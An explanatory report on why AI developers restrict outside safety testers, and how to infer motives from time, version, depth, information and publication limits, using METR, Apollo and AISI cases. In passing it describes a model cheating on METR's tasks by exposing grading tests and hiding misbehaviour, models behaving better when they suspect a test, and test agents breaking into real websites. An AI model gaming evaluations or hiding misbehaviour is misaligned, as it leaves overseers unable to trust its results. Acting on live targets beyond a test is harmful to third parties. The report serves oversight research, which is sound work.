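# Judging why AI developers limit outside testing of their models: security, commercial and schedule motives

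## What outside testers are given, and who decides

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by people the developer does not employ. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other developers of the most capable ("frontier") models invite such testers, usually before a release. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user. Summaries of their results often appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks.

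Outside testers seldom get all the access they want. An access limit is any restriction on a tester's time, model version, depth of inspection, information or right to publish. A developer may limit access because it fears that someone will steal the model or that a competitor will learn how it works, or because it plans to release the model soon. These cases can look identical from outside, and developers have seldom said which one applies.

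### Who does the testing

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free access to their models. Apollo Research specialises in deception, in which a model covertly pursues its own aim while misleading its developer or user. Apollo Research reports in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that it has worked with all the frontier labs on tests before release.

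Two government bodies do similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building a testing team since November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and, as MeriTalk reported, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Participation is voluntary. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had done more than 40 assessments by then, some of them of unreleased models.

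Developers also contract people for specific tasks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how a panel of specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that answers any request, and scored how much it would help a novice. It also reports that OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and that some decline. Anthropic has brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

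Companies have several reasons to let outside testers in. OpenAI mentions the danger that a team checking its own work will confirm what it already believes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points to specialised or classified areas where the developer may lack the data or the expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so it shows the material to evaluators, who then report their conclusions. These evaluators examine the material on the public's behalf, but can vouch only for what they saw.

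These are the developers' own accounts, and outside testing also serves their commercial and political interests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies use outside results to persuade governments and customers that a model is safe enough to release. Naming a respected tester in the system card helps with that even when the tester saw fairly little.

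### Five things a developer can restrict

Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. When judging motives, it helps to split the first category in two, because which version a tester gets and how far inside it the tester may look are separate decisions with different downsides. Publication rights also belong on the list, since a tester may see a great deal but be allowed to disclose very little of it.

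Time is the easiest part of testers' access to measure. Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, testers can run public benchmarks and basic attacks and will find the obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat the ones that failed.

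The version testers get matters because a developer saves many snapshots ("checkpoints") during training and then adds safety training and filters. A tester who gets only the finished product may see a refusal where the underlying model could answer, which is why OpenAI had cybersecurity and biosafety testers try versions both with and without safety measures. Until recently, testers often got the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally and recent incidents arose much earlier in development.

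Depth runs from the outside of the model inwards:

- At the shallow end, called black-box access, the tester types in questions and reads the answers.
- A tester may also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR and Apollo Research have had this in their OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).
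- Further in are the weights, the numbers that training sets and that make up the model, and the activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Full access to these internals, together with the ability to retrain the model, goes by the name white-box access.
- Training records are a separate kind of material: transcripts of what the model did during training, and the data and rewards that shaped it.

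Deeper access lets testers run experiments that they couldn't run by prompting a model alone. For example, models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Working with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove passages in which it speculated about being tested. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When the researchers inserted such passages instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Written reasoning doesn't reveal all such suspicion, however. Apollo Research cites an Anthropic result in which the company's Mythos Preview model voiced suspicion of a test in 0.8% of cases, while probes of its activations detected unspoken suspicion in 6.5%.

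Deeper access also carries more risk, as developers say. Even log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next word, have allowed researchers to work out a model's internal dimensions. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester with access to activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) might recover some of the weights.

Background information is whatever the developer tells testers about the model beyond letting them use it. If a model fails to answer a question about a pathogen, it may not know the answer, or the developer's standing instructions may forbid it to reply. A tester who has read the instructions can tell which. The amount of information developers share varies widely. At one end, METR once received only a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues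 place full internal reports and transcripts of attempted attacks at the other end.

Outside testers can see much more than they are allowed to publish. In a case from November 2026, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could freely state its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this, and did so at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

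Limits on time and access also compound each other. A team with only five days can make little use of permission to inspect activations, and more time may not help much if the team has the wrong checkpoint. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, lists METR, Apollo Research and CAISI as lacking both the time and the model access that rigorous tests need.

### Who sets the terms

In most cases the developer sets all five, by contract. The terms of one agreement from November 2026 are unusually clear because the tester published them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is sending staff to work inside OpenAI for six weeks as embedded evaluators, outside testers with some of the access that employees have. They may use "a handful" of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI will also show them selected internal tests, many transcripts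 from earlier training runs and its written safety arguments. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about the internal-only models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on, and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

In return, Transluce got the right to report which requests OpenAI approved, which it declined and how that affected the conclusions. Apollo Research calls such a right meta-transparency, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as an essential part of Apollo's own arrangement with OpenAI. A public record of refusals is a good start for anyone who wants to know why a developer refused a request.

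The developer also has some control over which questions outside testers examine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before a tester makes them public. By default, OpenAI gives testers models and information meant for the public. It gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it, but OpenAI decides when that is the case. Excerpts from its standard contract also require testers to get its written approval before publishing.

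Developers' control over access has limits. Testers can refuse to take part, and well-known ones can negotiate. Governments can also apply pressure, as when CAISI renegotiated its older agreements in 2026 to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The EU code asks for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, doesn't specify what that means in practice.

Some gaps in outside testing have causes other than a developer's refusal. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, chiefly unpublished test questions, which become useless once a model has trained on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) treat this as half of the access problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. In other cases, outsiders lack the means to run the test. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous a malicious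 user could make the model by retraining it. It asked outside assessors to review its method and results instead of repeating the experiment, explaining that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it did change the procedure in response to the assessors' feedback.

### Stated reason, motive and pretext

A stated reason is the explanation that a developer, evaluator or government gives publicly for an access limit. The motive is the actual reason for the limit, whether or not anyone stated it. A pretext is a stated reason that did not lead to the limit, given in place of the motive.

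Suppose an outside tester asks a company for access to the activations of its new model. The head of product refuses because the access would take three weeks to set up and the launch is in two. Nobody consults the security team. When a journalist later asks about the refusal, the press office says that activations could help a thief reconstruct the model. That risk is real, but citing it is a pretext, because the head of product refused before anyone had considered theft and would have refused even without the risk.

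Now suppose the head of security was in the meeting and raised the same risk, and the head of product gave weight to both the risk and the launch date. The motives are then mixed, meaning that two or more considerations contributed to the same limit. The press office's answer is incomplete, perhaps conveniently, but it is not a pretext.

Neither an expert's confirmation that a security risk exists nor a critic's point about the launch date shows why a developer limited outside testing. Readers who infer the motive from the risk alone may accept a pretext, and those who infer it from the launch date alone may dismiss a real security concern.

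The word "security" also makes motives harder to judge, because people use it for more than one thing. Charnock and colleagues count both leaks of intellectual property and leaks that help attackers as security risks, and a single theft can be both. In Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), the worry about stolen weights is that someone might misuse them, or publish them and so reduce what the company has to sell. Anthropic at least separates the two, explaining that it withholds some information because it would be useful to malicious actors and some, like compute or training information, because it is commercially sensitive.

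Even a fairly specific explanation can leave the motive unclear. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A company might remove such information to protect its lead, because it thinks a faster race is more dangerous for everybody, or for both reasons.

### Why the motive matters

The practical reason to care is that each motive calls for a different remedy.

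A developer that fears theft or misuse can give testers the same access in a safer way. Testers can study the model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can also work on site, with temporary accounts and a log of everything they open. Apollo Research has suggested secure rooms like those governments use for classified material. For training records, it has proposed that a third party review the sensitive internals and report only its conclusion. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably handle the security problem, though they base this largely on practice in other industries. Some of the more ambitious tools are not ready. Secure enclaves, which let a tester compute on data without seeing it, still need all parties online at once, and privacy-preserving tools in general are still inefficient for very large computations.

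When the schedule limits testing, testers need more time, which in practice means starting earlier. Testers tend to play down the drawback that the model may change so much over 20 business days that the version they examined is not the one that ships. Giving them earlier checkpoints, followed by a shorter check of the final one, would avoid much of this problem. Longer tests also take up the developer's staff time, which a dedicated liaison and standard terms would help reduce.

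Commercial limits are harder to overcome, because the developer objects to what the tester may learn or publish, and a secure room can't fully remove that objection. Someone has to make refusal less attractive to the developer, through a rule or bargaining. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried bargaining in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the same access as a developer's own highly privileged employees, and for redactions to be time-limited and confined to a short list of critical interests. That list includes intellectual property as well as security and public safety, so even these advocates of access accept that a commercial motive can be legitimate.

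A remedy aimed at the wrong motive will fail or do harm. A secure testing room addresses security concerns, but it doesn't help a tester who gets access only five days before launch. If lawmakers wrongly believe that security is only an excuse and compel a developer to hand over activations, the law could expose the model's weights.

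## List the possible reasons for a limit and what each would predict

The motive behind an access limit should have shaped its details. If a company cut a test short because of a launch date, delaying the launch should give the testers more days. If it feared theft, better security at the tester's office should give them more days, but a delayed launch should not. Outsiders can check these predictions without knowing what the company discussed internally. The predictions help only where they differ between motives, though, and many of the limits that testers meet would follow from more than one motive.

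### Theft through the tester

An outside tester needs accounts, machines and usually an API key, a string of characters that lets software use the model. Each gives a thief another way in, and the developer has much less control over them than over its own systems.

Attackers do target outside testers. At the end of August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems from earlier in the year. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app built with an AI coding tool. A flaw in the app turned off the login without warning, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use a lot of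 computing and produce many spurious errors, and partly because it wasn't billed for the credits.

The developer lost computing time, but the stolen key worked only for models that were already public, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

An attack in May came closer to the unreleased models. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get hold of frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to search METR's public websites for weaknesses. Around the same time, a bug in METR's online transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible, including some output from sensitive models that METR had put there by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had made a passing attempt to get in through the viewer, but METR saw no sign that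 they had found the bug, and it believes that nobody took sensitive data in either attack.

So the fear of theft through testers has a real basis. It also leads to a prediction, because the weaknesses were specific and METR could fix them. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and set alerts for unusual use of its keys. In February, METR (2026) had already described some older protections: only the researchers working on an evaluation could see the model's output, most services accepted logins only from approved devices, and METR had its security tested at least once a year.

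A developer that limits access for fear of theft should want to know about a tester's security measures. It should give more access to a tester that has them than to one that doesn't, and more to the same tester once its security improves. If the limit stays the same however secure the tester is, fear of theft is a poor explanation, unless the developer is worried about attackers whom no tester could keep out.

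Government hackers may be such attackers. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Relaying that report, Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter had placed both companies at or just below level 3 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale of how well a developer protects its weights. At level 3 a company can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop a state. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, put both below level 3.

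Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But the company had conceded much of RAND's point in August. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

How much extra risk a tester adds depends on the attacker. A gang that can't break into OpenAI may well be able to break into a small nonprofit, so a tester can add a lot of risk from gangs. Fairly ordinary safeguards at the tester should remove much of that risk. A state that can already break into the developer gains less from going through the tester, though it would presumably use whichever route was easier.

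A company that cites state hackers when it turns a tester away should also be worried enough to spend heavily on its own defences. The evidence is mixed. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. But Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that the companies have begun recruiting from the intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. Because hiring costs money, it is better evidence of real worry than a press statement, but it doesn't show why a company turned down a particular tester.

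### Harm from the test itself

Some tests are dangerous even if nobody steals anything. Testers measuring hacking ability often use an unfiltered version of the model, and some also connect it to the internet because a real attacker would be online.

A hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went wrong in July 2026, when AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and this happened in 10 of the runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

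A mistake at Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for OpenAI, had a more direct effect. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. A model took the real site for part of the exercise, broke into it, and operated it with login details it had found.

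Both incidents were failures of containment, which better security on the testers' accounts would not have prevented. A developer worried about a repeat would therefore be expected to restrict how risky tests are set up. OpenAI announced a review along those lines, covering how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards and what it expects of testers on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. This worry gives a developer no reason to refuse a tester who only wants to read transcripts.

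AISI's response is a good example of a limit tied to safeguards. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a rethink of how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. AISI is a tester and imposed the pause on itself, with no launch date to meet or product to sell. If a developer limits access for the same reason, its limit should also apply to the riskiest tests and come with conditions that a tester can meet.

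The timing of a limit is a weaker clue. When a model misbehaves, as in AISI's incident, it frightens the developer's security team and also embarrasses the company, so tighter access in the following weeks could be a reaction to either. New rules on internet access would suggest a safety motive, while new restrictions on what testers may publish would suggest embarrassment.

### Commercial interest

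A company may limit access for commercial reasons, such as fear of being copied or of looking bad, and different reasons can lead to different limits.

A company can copy another company's model without a break-in by collecting the model's answers in bulk and training its own model on them, which is called distillation. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had accused China-based AI companies of doing this to leading US models. Written reasoning is especially useful to a copier because it contains the steps as well as the answer. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that stolen reasoning could make distillation cheaper.

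A developer therefore has a commercial reason to hide a model's raw chain of thought, even from testers it trusts. METR classes hidden chains of thought and the outputs of private models as sensitive. A tester's API key would also be useful to someone trying to copy a model. Testers send models huge numbers of automated questions, so a thief doing the same might not stand out, as METR found in March.

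Like theft of the weights, distillation is both a commercial and a security problem, so a company's decision to hide its model's reasoning doesn't show which of the two it had in mind. How it treats material that matters to only one kind of outsider is better evidence. A training budget would interest a competitor but is of little use to a hacker. Attackers badly want a working method for getting past a model's filters, while competitors could probably find their own. A company that guards the budget more closely than the method is probably thinking about competitors.

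Launch plans are commercially sensitive as well. METR puts release dates in its highest sensitivity category, along with architecture, training processes and internal incidents. Outputs of unreleased models are in a lower category. Only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know which developer's model they have or when the evaluation is due, and they use a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns its staff that they can reveal information by confirming that they don't have access to a model or by betting on public prediction markets.

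If a company limits testing mainly to protect its launch plans, we would expect it to bring in few testers and bring them in late. It has no particular reason to deny them access to the model's activations. The limit should end on launch day, when the plans become public.

The least respectable commercial motive is fear of what testers will find. In an early 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy observed that developers have incentives to downplay the risks of their models. A company can act on that incentive by giving testers only shallow access or by controlling what they publish afterwards.

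If a developer limits testing to protect its image, redactions should fall on unflattering passages and spare flattering ones that contain just as much technical detail. Access should be narrowest on subjects where the company's own tests went badly, and a tester who found problems last time may not be invited back. Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because they can't see the deleted passages or the internal results. A tester's silence isn't much evidence that the developer restricted what they could say. METR's own policy tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and to avoid sweeping statements about what any company's models can do, so they might keep quiet after a test even if the developer had asked for nothing.

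### The launch schedule

Schedule pressure can limit a test without anybody deciding to limit it. If a company sets a launch date months ahead and training takes longer than planned, keeping that date leaves less time between the last checkpoint and the launch, which is when outside testing happens. That time shrinks further if a competitor announces a model and the company brings its own launch forward. In 2025, press reports based on unnamed sources described compressed testing of OpenAI's o3.

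Schedule pressure affects more than the number of testing days. Testers may get an unfinished checkpoint because the final one doesn't exist yet, and engineers may have no time to set up access to activations or write proper background notes.

Schedule pressure also reduces the time the company's own safety team has for testing, whereas fear of theft by outsiders gives no reason to cut internal testing. A tight schedule is therefore a good explanation if employees and outsiders both had a week, but not if employees had three months with the same checkpoint.

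A schedule limit should also ease after release. If a tester was refused access to activations in the week before launch and asks again a month later, lack of time no longer explains a refusal. But a limit meant to protect launch plans would also end at release, so a delayed launch is a better way to tell the two apart. Suppose a company gives testers five days and then postpones the launch by three weeks for an unrelated reason. If time was the problem, the testers should get most of the extra three weeks. If the company wanted to keep its plans quiet, it would more likely still give them five days and postpone those along with the launch.

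### Reasons that observers tend to forget

Governments can tell a developer to restrict access, or ask it to. The White House request of September 2026, in the dispute over the UK institute and that month's new models, is an example. In its data categories, METR treats models as sensitive if a government has restricted access to them, even when they are otherwise public.

An official instruction should affect several developers at about the same time, apply to particular models or kinds of tester, and start and stop on official dates. A company under instruction may not be free to explain itself, so its silence could look like evasion. Evidence of an instruction would not settle the government's own motive, which could be security or protecting the country's commercial lead. The UK institute is particularly exposed to this kind of pressure, because an American company has more to fear from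 disappointing the US government than the British one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

A developer's lawyers also have reasons to limit outside testing. When a model under test breaks into a third party's website, as happened at Irregular, someone may have to pay for the damage, and a contract written for ordinary software may not specify who. GitHub, which hosts the software project in the AISI incident, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. Lawyers may also worry that transcripts contain customers' personal data, or that a court will order the company to hand over an outside tester's criticisms. Open Philanthropy listed liability protection for evaluators among its open questions.

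Legal caution tends to produce standard clauses that apply to every tester, trusted or not, and to delay the start of testing while the two sides negotiate. A better contract should ease these limits, but more guards at the tester's office won't.

A developer may also limit testing to save money, computing capacity and staff time. The $600,000 that METR's thief used up suggests how much free computing a developer may be offering. Even legitimate testers run into shortages. METR says its large evaluations of unreleased models regularly hit rate limits, which cap how much a user may ask of a model in a given time. Staff time can be even scarcer, because the engineers who could give a tester access to activations may be the ones trying to finish the model.

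A company short of money or staff should agree to requests that need little of either and refuse those that need a lot, however sensitive the material is. A tester can check this by offering to pay for the computing or to send its own engineer. If the company still refuses, a shortage of money or staff wasn't the main reason.

### Where the predictions overlap

Short tests and refused access to activations are the two limits that testers complain about most, and also the hardest to interpret. A company might keep a test short because its schedule is tight, it wants to keep the launch quiet, it is short of staff or it fears bad findings. It might refuse access to activations because it is worried about thieves or competitors, or because it has no engineer to spare.

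Comparing the access a company gives one tester with what it refuses another is more informative than looking at either decision alone. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them, for a report it published between March and June 2026. Deep access is therefore possible for at least some testers on some occasions. If one of these companies refuses similar access to another tester, the differences between the two cases may suggest why. If the other tester had weaker security, concern about theft is a reasonable explanation. If its security was just as good but the launch was a week away, schedule pressure is a better explanation.

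A developer may have several motives for a limit, so removing one may change only part of it. A tester might improve its security and receive the activations, yet still have only five days. That would be good evidence that security had limited the depth of access, but it would not explain the five days. Observers should therefore judge each dimension of access separately before looking for one motive behind them all.

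The table shows what each motive predicts for each of the five dimensions. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least one other motive shares, so observing the predicted limit doesn't distinguish between those motives. A dash means the motive gives little or no reason for a limit on that dimension. For example, if a company cites theft and also shortens the test, it probably had another reason for shortening it.

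| Motive | Time | Model version | Depth | Information | Publication | What should ease the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of theft or misuse | — | Unfiltered and unreleased versions withheld* | Weights and activations withheld* | Details useful to attackers withheld | Details useful to attackers removed | Better safeguards at the tester, or work on site |
| Fear of harm during tests | Pause after an incident | Filtered version only, in risky tests* | — | — | — | Better containment and monitoring |
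| Trade secrets and copying | — | Unreleased versions withheld* | Activations and raw reasoning withheld* | Architecture and training methods withheld | Technical details removed, flattering or not | The secret losing its value |
| Launch secrecy | Test starts just before launch* | Unreleased versions withheld until late* | — | Release plans withheld | Embargo until launch | Release* |
| Fear of bad findings | Short test* | Filtered version only* | Shallow access* | Known failures and incidents withheld | Unflattering passages removed, flattering ones kept | Little, unless the results are good |
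| Launch schedule | Short test* | Late or unfinished checkpoint* | Only what needs no set-up* | Thin, hurried notes* | — | Release*, or a delayed launch |
| Government instruction | Starts and stops on official dates | Particular models withheld | Depends on the instruction | Depends on the instruction | Company may be unable to give its reason | A change in the instruction |
| Legal caution | Late start during contract talks* | Filtered version only* | Transcripts with personal data withheld | Legally risky documents withheld | Same approval clause for every tester | Agreed terms on liability |
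| Staff time and computing cost | Short test, with caps on use* | Filtered version only* | Only what needs no set-up* | Thin notes* | — | The tester's own money or staff |

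## Read the limits that evaluators report and count the reasons given

To use these predictions, an observer first has to find out which limits applied. The main source is the evaluator caveat, a tester's statement of what its access did not allow it to check or conclude. Testers publish caveats in their own reports, and developers reprint some of them in system cards. Most are a sentence or two long, and people looking for a motive often infer more from them than the text supports.

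### Taking a caveat apart

Before asking about motive, it helps to know what the developer limited, who wrote the caveat about it, who could change the caveat before publication, and whether it gives a reason for the limit.

METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 is a good one to practise on. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days before Anthropic released the model in September. METR tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and called the evaluation preliminary.

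The obvious limit is time, since ten business days is half of what the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Depth of access was probably limited too, because APIs are normally black-box. But METR doesn't mention asking for more time or deeper access. Perhaps the five tasks needed only ten days, in which case the test was short because it was small, and nobody had refused a request for more.

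METR drafted the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text, which Anthropic published in the system card. A reader can't tell which organization wrote which words.

METR attaches no cause to the ten days, and a short test fits several motives about equally well.

A developer's summary can also omit an evaluator's caveats. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It then adds: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." METR had written that it did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but someone who reads only the executive summary will not learn that METR's evaluation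 was preliminary or how long it lasted.

Six weeks later METR published a less reassuring finding on a related question, this time after seeing a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two assessments covered different models and drew on different evidence, so we can't conclude that deeper access in September would have changed the earlier result, but "consistent with" is still a weak phrase when the tester has seen only a little.

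### Weak results that better access would not have fixed

A tester may fail to reach a firm conclusion for reasons unrelated to the developer. METR's reports on three generations of OpenAI models show how much the causes can vary.

In April 2025 METR published a preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini. It warned that it had tested the models in a relatively short time and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model take actions and use tools. It thought more effort might have improved the models' performance. OpenAI may have been responsible for the short time, but the simple scaffolds were METR's own, though more time might have let it build better ones. METR didn't say why the time was short. Press reports gave a reason, based on unnamed sources, and it is easy to remember those reports and METR's warning as a single piece of evidence.

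By August 2025, METR was getting more information from OpenAI than it had for o3. For GPT-5 it received full reasoning traces and background information, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR concluded that GPT-5 did not pose a catastrophic risk through automated AI research, escaping and copying itself, or sabotage. In exchange for the extra information, METR accepted a confidentiality agreement and a review by OpenAI's lawyers before publication, which left it less free to discuss its work than it had been with o3.

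METR (2026) had more access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it could not produce a time horizon that it trusted. It received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also received the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

The trouble was that Sol cheated. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it dug out source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software, and the estimate depended on what it did with those attempts:

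| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Access to Sol's activations would not have repaired the test suite, and METR doesn't blame OpenAI for the failure. It would be a mistake to count this as an access limit, though someone who saw only the words "not robust" might easily do so.

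The same post does report an access limit, though less prominently. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because that suggested OpenAI would also detect something worse. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR could not be sure whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. Telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, and METR wrote that traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide it. This limit comes from the format of the testing and is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI turned down a request.

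METR had no reliable measurement of its own, so it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared when it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

The delayed-launch test can be partly applied to Sol's release. On 26 June, the day METR published, OpenAI opened Sol only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes that restriction to a request from the US government. The full system card followed on 9 July. If the launch schedule had limited METR's testing, those 13 days would have given it time to continue. METR lists no second evaluation of Sol, but it doesn't report asking for one either, so the delay tells us little. The preview card is more useful as an example of a stated reason, because it names both the restriction and who asked for it. But that restriction applied to customers, so the same reason shouldn't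 be used to explain limits on testers.

Sometimes the tester decides to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research had tested early versions of the model and found no flagrant misalignment. But because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, which would have taken considerable time. It gave no formal assessment. Apollo's first reasons were the model's behaviour and the immaturity of the tests, though an observer tallying missing assessments might count this one against Anthropic. Time was also a factor, and the summary doesn't settle whether Anthropic would have allowed more time if Apollo had asked.

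### What the developer could remove

A developer's right to approve a report affects what readers can learn about every other limit.

In the Sol report, METR explains that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR says the informal understanding was that these reviewers would check for confidential material and intellectual property and leave conclusions about risk alone. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

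This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not use its review to soften METR's findings, because METR was in a position to know and volunteered the awkward fact about OpenAI's legal rights. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI wanted those rights. A company that mainly feared leaks could have asked only for the power to remove secrets. OpenAI had a broader power and, by METR's account, used it narrowly. Lawyers often ask for more than their client expects to need, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI chose not to use the broader power or its lawyers had requested it only as a routine precaution.

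METR's October review of Anthropic is a harder case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of the company's safeguards. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the public evidence would have.

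Yet the review opens with a statement that Anthropic made no redactions to it. Both can be true because Anthropic had withheld the examples from a different document, its own risk report. A reader who checks only whether the developer redacted the review would miss this important omission.

Anthropic may have withheld the examples of weak monitoring because they were embarrassing, or because they could show a malicious user, or conceivably a future model trained on the text, how to escape notice. Their content fits an image motive and a security motive equally well. However, Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review, and it let METR tell the public that the hidden material reflected badly on the company. This is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic was mainly protecting its image, since vetoing a review by a well-known tester would have been embarrassing too.

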